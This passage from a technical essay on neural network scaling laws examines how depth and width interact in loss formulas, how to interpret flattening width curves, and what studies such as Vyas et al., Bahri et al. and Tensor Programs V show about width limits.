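so the best shape depends on the data. If ν is 1, depth should grow in proportion to width, and if ν is 2, doubling the width calls for four times the depth. Bordelon and colleagues find a loss with a term proportional to m^(−νβ) and another proportional to ℓ^(−β), where β describes how much of the task lies in the weak directions.

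This looks like a derivation of the additive formula, but they establish each term only when all the other resources are unlimited. That leaves room for an interaction when both width and depth are finite. A stripped-down version shows how large it can be. Let the network keep the m strongest directions and lose the rest, with ν and β both equal to 1. The loss is then approximately

1/m + e^(−2ℓ/m)/(2ℓ)

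The first term comes from the lost directions, and the second is the error that remains in the others. With unlimited width the loss is 1/(2ℓ), and with unlimited depth it is 1/m, just as in an additive formula. When both are finite, width and depth interact. Going from 16 layers to 32 lowers the loss by 0.009 at width 32 and by 0.013 at width 64, whereas the additive version, 1/m + 1/(2ℓ), gives 0.016 at both widths. Extra layers can improve only the directions that the network has room for, so they help a wider network more. The best depth is still proportional to width.

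### Adding softmax

Real transformers use softmax, which can concentrate attention on a few tokens. In a very long prompt, some example lies arbitrarily close to the new input, and *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single softmax layer can find it and copy its answer. Extra depth then brings no benefit on that task, whatever the pattern of variances.

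They then set a harder task, in which the model must average the answers of the two closest examples. Attention without softmax stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax, the loss above a fixed floor fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every pattern of variances they tried. In this network the prediction is an average of ℓ separate predictions, one per layer, so the loss is exactly

C + (A − C)/ℓ

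where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. If A is 5 and C is 1, for example, the loss is 3 with two layers, 2 with four and 1.5 with eight. It can't fall below 1, because the layers share that part of the error.

The network averages its layers by design, since each layer reads the same unchanged examples and the network divides each layer's contribution by ℓ. The experiment shows that softmax layers trained this way retain enough independent error for the average to keep improving, but it does not show that a standard transformer behaves like an average. Versions closer to a standard transformer gave similar results, but there is no clear theory of why.

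Peng and colleagues don't address how depth and width interact, but their formula suggests one possibility. The quantity A − C corresponds to b and measures how much the layers' errors differ. A wider layer can compute more, so its errors may well be smaller. In that case b would fall as width grows, and extra layers would reduce the loss less in a wide network. Averaging can therefore explain a 1/ℓ curve at each width even if the curve differs between widths.

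### Formulas that agree on the same models

The additive fit has no cross terms, so it can't show whether depth and width interact. No formula fitted to the Farseer models could show this, because their widths are exactly proportional to their depths. The three formulas below give almost identical losses, about 572/m, for every network with an aspect ratio of 64. The last three columns show their predictions for a network that grows from 24 layers to 48 at fixed width.

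| Model-size loss | Gain at width 1,024 | Gain at width 2,048 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 381/m + 2.98/ℓ | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0 |
| 327/N^(1/3) | 0.101 | 0.063 | −0.04 |
| √((467/m)² + (5.16/ℓ)²) | 0.036 | 0.061 | +0.03 |

Liu and Gore find that Farseer's losses agree well with a formula in N^(1/3), which is equally good support for all three rows.

The Chinchilla models vary more in shape, so their losses contain some information about the interaction. But Liu and Gore report that a formula with only N and the number of tokens, which has the negative interaction in the middle row, also describes those losses well. A better test would add a cross term to the additive formula and estimate its size, with an error range. An interaction of a few hundredths of a nat would be several times the fit's typical error, but in models whose depth and width rise together, adjusting other constants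 could account for much of it.

Experiments at fixed width test the depth term more directly. If the loss contains b/ℓ, each doubling of depth must reduce the loss by half as much as the previous doubling, whatever the value of b. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained standard models of width 512, and the gains from each doubling shrank much more slowly than this.

| Change in layers | Measured gain | 2.98/ℓ | 327/N^(1/3) |
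|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.230 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.183 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.145 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.079 | 0.023 | 0.115 |

No other exponent fits either, because any single power of depth makes the gains shrink by the same factor at each doubling, and the measured factors are 0.95, 0.87 and 0.64. Poor tuning of the deepest models doesn't explain the mismatch with the 1/ℓ law, since better tuning would probably make the later gains even larger.

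These runs are strong evidence against the fitted depth term at width 512. They don't necessarily refute it for large models, because Liu and colleagues accept that cross terms may matter in small ones. But if cross terms explain the failure here, width and depth interact considerably at this width. Alternatively, extra layers may provide more room to store facts as well as more averaging. Repeating the series at widths of 1,024 and 2,048 would help distinguish these explanations.

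Fahim and Karim's critical depth, beyond which extra layers raise the loss, also conflicts with the formula. Under the b/ℓ term, each added layer lowers the loss at fixed width. A clear rise in loss with depth among well-tuned networks of the same width would rule the formula out.

### The shapes of released models

Liu and Gore also find that the shapes developers chose for GPT-3, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer all lie near the predicted ratio, with Farseer almost exactly on it. The table uses the Chinchilla constants to estimate how much higher the loss is for three released models and one 2026 design than it would be at an aspect ratio of 64. The last row is the 36-layer shape that did better in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, with its width estimated from the standard parameter formula.

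| Model | Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Extra loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 43 | 0.009 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 142 | 0.012 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 128 | 0.003 |
| Index SLM design, 1 billion | 36 | About 1,530 | About 42 | 0.006 |

The ratios differ by a factor of more than three, yet the estimated increases in loss are about as small as the difference between two runs with different random seeds. These estimates depend on the constants used. With constants fitted to the Pythia models, the estimated increase for the largest Pythia model is about 0.06 nats, which implies that the model is much too wide for its depth.

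Developers do not clearly follow one growth rule either. The three largest GPT-3 models keep width in proportion to depth, which is optimal under the additive formula. In the Chinchilla models, the ratio of width to depth rises by about a quarter each time the width doubles. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* estimates that sequential computation grows as the fourth root of model size. If the number of layers grows at that rate, the ratio of width to depth rises about 2.4-fold over a thousandfold increase in size. Liu, Liu and Gore, however, observe that developers seemed to add mainly depth beyond 70 billion parameters.

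These choices would be better evidence if we knew that each developer had compared many shapes and kept the one with the lowest loss. Liu and Gore think developers probably did explore different ratios, but Liu and colleagues aren't sure that the GPT-3 and Chinchilla teams did. A developer may copy an earlier model or prefer wide layers for their speed. When the loss is this flat near its minimum, a developer can choose a shape for such reasons and barely raise the loss.

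## What a flattening width curve can mean

At a fixed depth, the loss often falls as a network gets wider and then levels off. Cheng and colleagues saw this pattern in their image classifiers and took it to mean that width only makes the gains from depth more reliable. The curve has at least four other possible causes, and more than one can apply at once.

| Possible cause | What to try | Expected result |
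|---|---|---|
| Depth, data or irreducible error sets a floor | Add layers or data and repeat the width curve | The plateau drops, unless the error is irreducible |
| The network already behaves like an infinitely wide one | Compare predictions on individual examples | Networks of different widths agree |
| Width has already made a weak signal visible in finite data | Add data | The bend moves to smaller widths |
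| The learning rate doesn't suit wide networks | Retune it at each width | Wide networks improve again |
| The curve is a power law on linear axes | Compare the gains from successive doublings | Each gain is the same fraction of the one before |

### A plateau without an interaction

A width curve can flatten even when depth and width don't interact. Suppose the loss above its irreducible minimum is 128/m + 1/ℓ nats, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. With 8 layers, widening from 512 to 4,096 lowers it from 0.375 to 0.156, and further widening brings it closer to 0.125, the depth term. Going from 8 to 32 layers lowers the loss by 0.094 at every width.

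Now subtract a cross term, 256/(mℓ), so that extra layers help more in wide networks. In the table, small mismatches come from rounding.

| | Width 512 | Width 4,096 | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross term, 8 layers | 0.375 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| No cross term, 32 layers | 0.281 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Gain from 24 more layers | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| With cross term, 8 layers | 0.313 | 0.148 | 0.125 |
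| With cross term, 32 layers | 0.266 | 0.061 | 0.031 |
| Gain from 24 more layers | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.094 |

The plateaus have the same height with and without the cross term, so their height can't show whether depth and width interact. The shape of a single width curve can't show this either, because at 8 layers the formula is 96/m + 0.125 with the cross term and 128/m + 0.125 without it, and both have the same form. We can only see the interaction by comparing depths. Without the cross term, widening from 512 to 4,096 lowers the loss by 0.219 nats at both 8 and 32 layers. With it, the loss falls by 0.164 nats at 8 layers and 0.205 at 32.

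This cross term also creates a threshold at width 256. The depth-dependent part of the loss is (1 − 256/m)/ℓ, so extra layers don't change the loss at that width and raise it in narrower networks. If we add the cross term instead of subtracting it, extra layers help narrow networks more than wide ones, but the plateaus still don't move.

An experimenter who used only wide networks would probably miss the interaction between depth and width. The gain from the extra layers rises only from 0.088 at width 4,096 to 0.091 at width 8,192, a smaller difference than changing the random seed can produce. Detecting the interaction requires testing widths where the curve is still steep.

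Large language models should also show such floors. In Liu and Gore's formula, the width term makes up only a third of the reducible loss when a model has the best shape and amount of data for its computing budget. Widening that model without limit would remove only this third. The loss would then level off, though more text and more layers could still lower it.

### Curves that only look flat

A power law can look flat even if it has no floor. On a linear graph of 128/m, where m is the width and runs from 512 to 16,384, the last doubling of width fills the right half but accounts for only 3 per cent of the fall. On logarithmic axes, the same curve is a straight line.

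*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes a small artificial model in which the part of the final loss that depends on width m falls as m^(−1.30) between widths 32 and 512. This part falls to 7 per cent of its width-32 value at width 256, and to 3 per cent at width 512. These two points would nearly coincide on a linear graph, although the doubling from 256 to 512 cuts this part of the loss by 59 per cent.

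A power law with a floor bends even on logarithmic axes. Liu and Gore subtract the fitted floor and the other terms to reveal the width term, so their result depends on how well they estimated those terms. Comparing the gains from successive doublings of width, as with the depth runs at width 512, doesn't require these estimates. Under a power law, each gain is a constant fraction of the previous one, whatever the floor, but if widening stops helping at some width, the gains fall to zero there.

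The diminishing returns from widening the carried vector in hierarchical residuals may simply follow a power law. Doubling the vector's width gained 0.027 nats. Given that gain, a 1/m rule, where m is the width multiple, predicts a further 0.009 from going from double to triple width and 0.005 from triple to quadruple. The measured gains were 0.006 and −0.001, and random seeds could account for the differences.

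### A learning rate that suits only narrow networks

If an experimenter uses one learning rate at every width under the standard parameterisation, the widest networks may take steps that are too large, so the width curve can flatten early or turn upwards.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that wider networks always did better by the end of training under μP, but not under the standard parameterisation. In its largest test, 4-layer transformers ranged in width from 256 to 32,768 and used the same μP settings. Wider models matched or beat narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief period around 100 million tokens. That exception may be noise, since there was only one run per width. The result counts against the idea that too much width harms a shallow transformer, but it doesn't rule out a plateau.

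μP doesn't make tuning unnecessary. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), the best settings tend to stabilise as width increases, so they may still shift among narrow networks.

A badly scaled learning rate may be visible in the full training curve even when it can't be seen in the final loss. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained 3-block transformers of width 768 to 2,048 on chess games and on images turned into tokens. They trained each model for the compute-optimal length for its size. They then subtracted the estimated irreducible loss from each curve, divided the result by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves differed less between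 sizes than between random seeds in the later part of training.

To see why, suppose the reducible loss is the sum of a data term and a size term, both power laws. Compute-optimal training keeps the final values of the two terms in a fixed ratio, so both shrink by the same factor as the model grows. Dividing by the final loss cancels this factor. The larger models still reach lower losses, so matching curves of this kind don't indicate saturation.

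Qiu and colleagues then trained 7-layer fully connected networks of width 384 to 2,048 with the same learning rate at every width instead of μP. The curves no longer coincided, even among small networks whose final losses were almost the same under both rules. This makes the comparison a sensitive check, but it doesn't identify the fault, because lengthening training too quickly with model size also separated the curves. Retuning the wide networks is still the direct test.

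### Fluctuations and limited resolution

Two networks of the same shape make slightly different predictions if they start from different random weights. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, call the resulting error variance-limited. In a wide network, the variance of these predictions falls as 1/m, and it raises the average loss in proportion. With a fixed set of training examples, the loss therefore approaches that of an infinitely wide network as

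loss(m) ≈ loss(∞) + constant/m

The exponent of 1 doesn't depend on the data or the architecture.

Bahri and colleagues contrast this with resolution-limited error, which arises when data are plentiful but the network is too small to capture their detail. They picture the inputs as points on a smooth surface with d dimensions, which a network with N parameters divides into about N regions. Halving the diameter of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters. If the network fits a linear function in each region, the loss typically falls at least as fast as N^(−4/d). At that rate, with d equal to 16, doubling N cuts the loss by 16 per cent. The exponent depends on the data, and the loss keeps falling towards its irreducible minimum.

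To test the 1/m rule, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 100 examples, at widths from 64 to 11,585. They averaged 50 starting points at each width and subtracted an estimate of the infinite-width loss. The remainder shrank roughly in proportion to 1/m across several datasets and types of network. But nearly all these networks had widths much larger than the number of examples, whereas language models train on billions of tokens, far more than their width. The 1/m term that Liu and Gore fit to language models is therefore weak evidence of random fluctuations, especially since interference between features gives the same exponent.

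Both kinds of error can occur in the same model. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that, in linear models, the exponent for the scarcest resource depends on the data, while the exponents for the other resources are 1. If this carries over to deep networks, a 1/m approach to a plateau suggests that something other than width is the bottleneck. This pattern isn't proof, because the additive loss formula has a 1/m term at every width.

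Ensembles provide a more direct test of whether narrow networks do worse only because their predictions vary with the starting weights. Averaging the predictions of ten networks with different starting weights divides this variance by ten. If the variance is the only cause, a large ensemble of narrow networks should match one very wide network.

### Agreement between networks of different widths

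Two networks can have the same loss but make mistakes on different examples. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) therefore compared individual predictions as well as losses. They used μP and gave rough widths beyond which the loss curves were nearly the same.

| Training data | Type of network | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
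| CIFAR-5m, one pass through 5 million artificial images | ResNet | 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes with altered copies of the images | ResNet | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles | Transformer | About 4,000 |

Predictions on individual test examples also grew more alike with width, as did the transformers' attention patterns. This is good evidence that such networks approach an infinite-width limit. It doesn't rule out a loss floor set by depth, because widening a network doesn't add layers. In the invented formula above, an infinitely wide network with 8 layers still has a loss of 0.125. Comparing predictions across widths shows whether width has nearly reached its limit, while adding layers can reveal what sets the floor.

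On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of different widths agreed early in training, but the narrower ones later fell behind. The width needed for agreement therefore rises with the length of training. Wikitext-103 has only about 100 million words, so a model trained on trillions of tokens may need to be much wider than 4,000 before extra width stops mattering. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) likewise finds exact agreement with the infinite-width limit only if the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed as width grows. In linear networks, it also finds effects that depend on the ratio of examples processed to width.

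Vyas and colleagues fitted C/m^β + D to the training losses late in training, and the fit explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. For both ImageNet and Wikitext-103, β was clearly different from 1, so the simple fluctuation formula no longer applied. Their ensembles confirmed this, because averaging narrow networks helped but a single wide network still did better. Most of the harm from narrowness was therefore a systematic error that all the narrow networks shared.

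Vyas and colleagues trace this error to the speed of learning. In a simplified model, the network learns some patterns in the data quickly and others slowly. The range of speeds hardly changes with width, but in a narrow network more of the task depends on the slow patterns. They found similar, though small, differences in the features of trained ResNets.

Training repeatedly on the same data can weaken the agreement between networks of different widths. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images, the widest networks still differed in training loss, although their errors on new images became consistent. When half of 50,000 training images had random labels, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Agreement in single-pass training therefore doesn't guarantee agreement in the CIFAR networks of Cheng and colleagues, which could train for up to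 1,000 passes.

The result also depends on how the weights and learning rate scale with width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that only some scaling rules let an infinitely wide network learn new features. Vyas and colleagues found their consistency only with rules that allow this feature learning. A curve that flattens under other rules may be approaching the performance of a network that can't learn features, and its plateau is weak evidence of what a well-scaled wide network could do.

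The width a network needs can depend on its depth, because random fluctuations in plain networks build up with the ratio of depth to width. Recurrent networks apply the same matrix at every step, and departures from the infinite-width limit can matter sooner in them, after a number of steps proportional to the square root of the width, according to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026). Ignoring constants, that is about 32 steps at width 1,024, compared with about 1,000 layers in a plain network. The width at which the curve flattens could therefore reflect a real link with depth in plain and recurrent networks, but the argument doesn't extend to residual networks with suitably scaled branches.

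### Where the bend moves with more data

In Cheng and colleagues' account, more examples can substitute for more width. With ten times as many training and test examples, a network one tenth as wide has the same simplified bound on the chance of failure, so the width curve should flatten at a smaller width.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, found the opposite for random fluctuations. They trained ReLU networks to learn polynomials, with 20 training sets and 20 sets of starting weights for each setting. Small training sets left a large error at any width, which hid the effect of the fluctuations. With more data, the infinite-width error fell roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples, but the error from fluctuations stayed near 1/m, where m is the width. The two errors are equal when m is proportional to n²,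 so keeping them equal with ten times as much data requires 100 times the width. Averaging 20 networks removed much of the error at large n, which supports this explanation. Networks that learned features more strongly could use more data before fluctuations became the main source of error.

The additive loss formula gives a third explanation for a flattening width curve. Its data term is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of training tokens, so the width at which the width term equals the data term grows in proportion to that cube root.

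| Account | Width at the bend with ten times the data |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, with more training and test data | One tenth as large |
| Liu and Gore, width term equal to data term | 2.2 times as large |
| Atanasov and colleagues, polynomial task | 100 times as large |

For the last two accounts, the bend is the width at which the width-dependent error equals the other error being compared. A curve on logarithmic axes bends at roughly this width, so the bend can move without any interaction, as with Zhang and Hayou's depth curves. In the additive formula, a given increase in width lowers the loss by the same number of nats whatever the amount of data.

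A test of Cheng and colleagues' prediction should vary only the training data. However, most of their bound comes from the test set, so doubling the 50,000 CIFAR training images would lower the bound by only 8 per cent, and the predicted shift would be hard to detect. A clear shift towards larger widths would still be evidence against their explanation.

Vyas and colleagues found that longer training on fresh data increased the width needed for agreement. Bahri and colleagues trained Wide ResNets (residual networks with extra channels) at 1 to 12 times the basic width on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data. Up to a certain width, the loss fell faster with dataset size in wider networks. Beyond that width, widening the network further barely changed the rate. Below that width, more data therefore increases the relative advantage of wider networks, whereas Cheng and colleagues' account implies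 that data can partly replace width.
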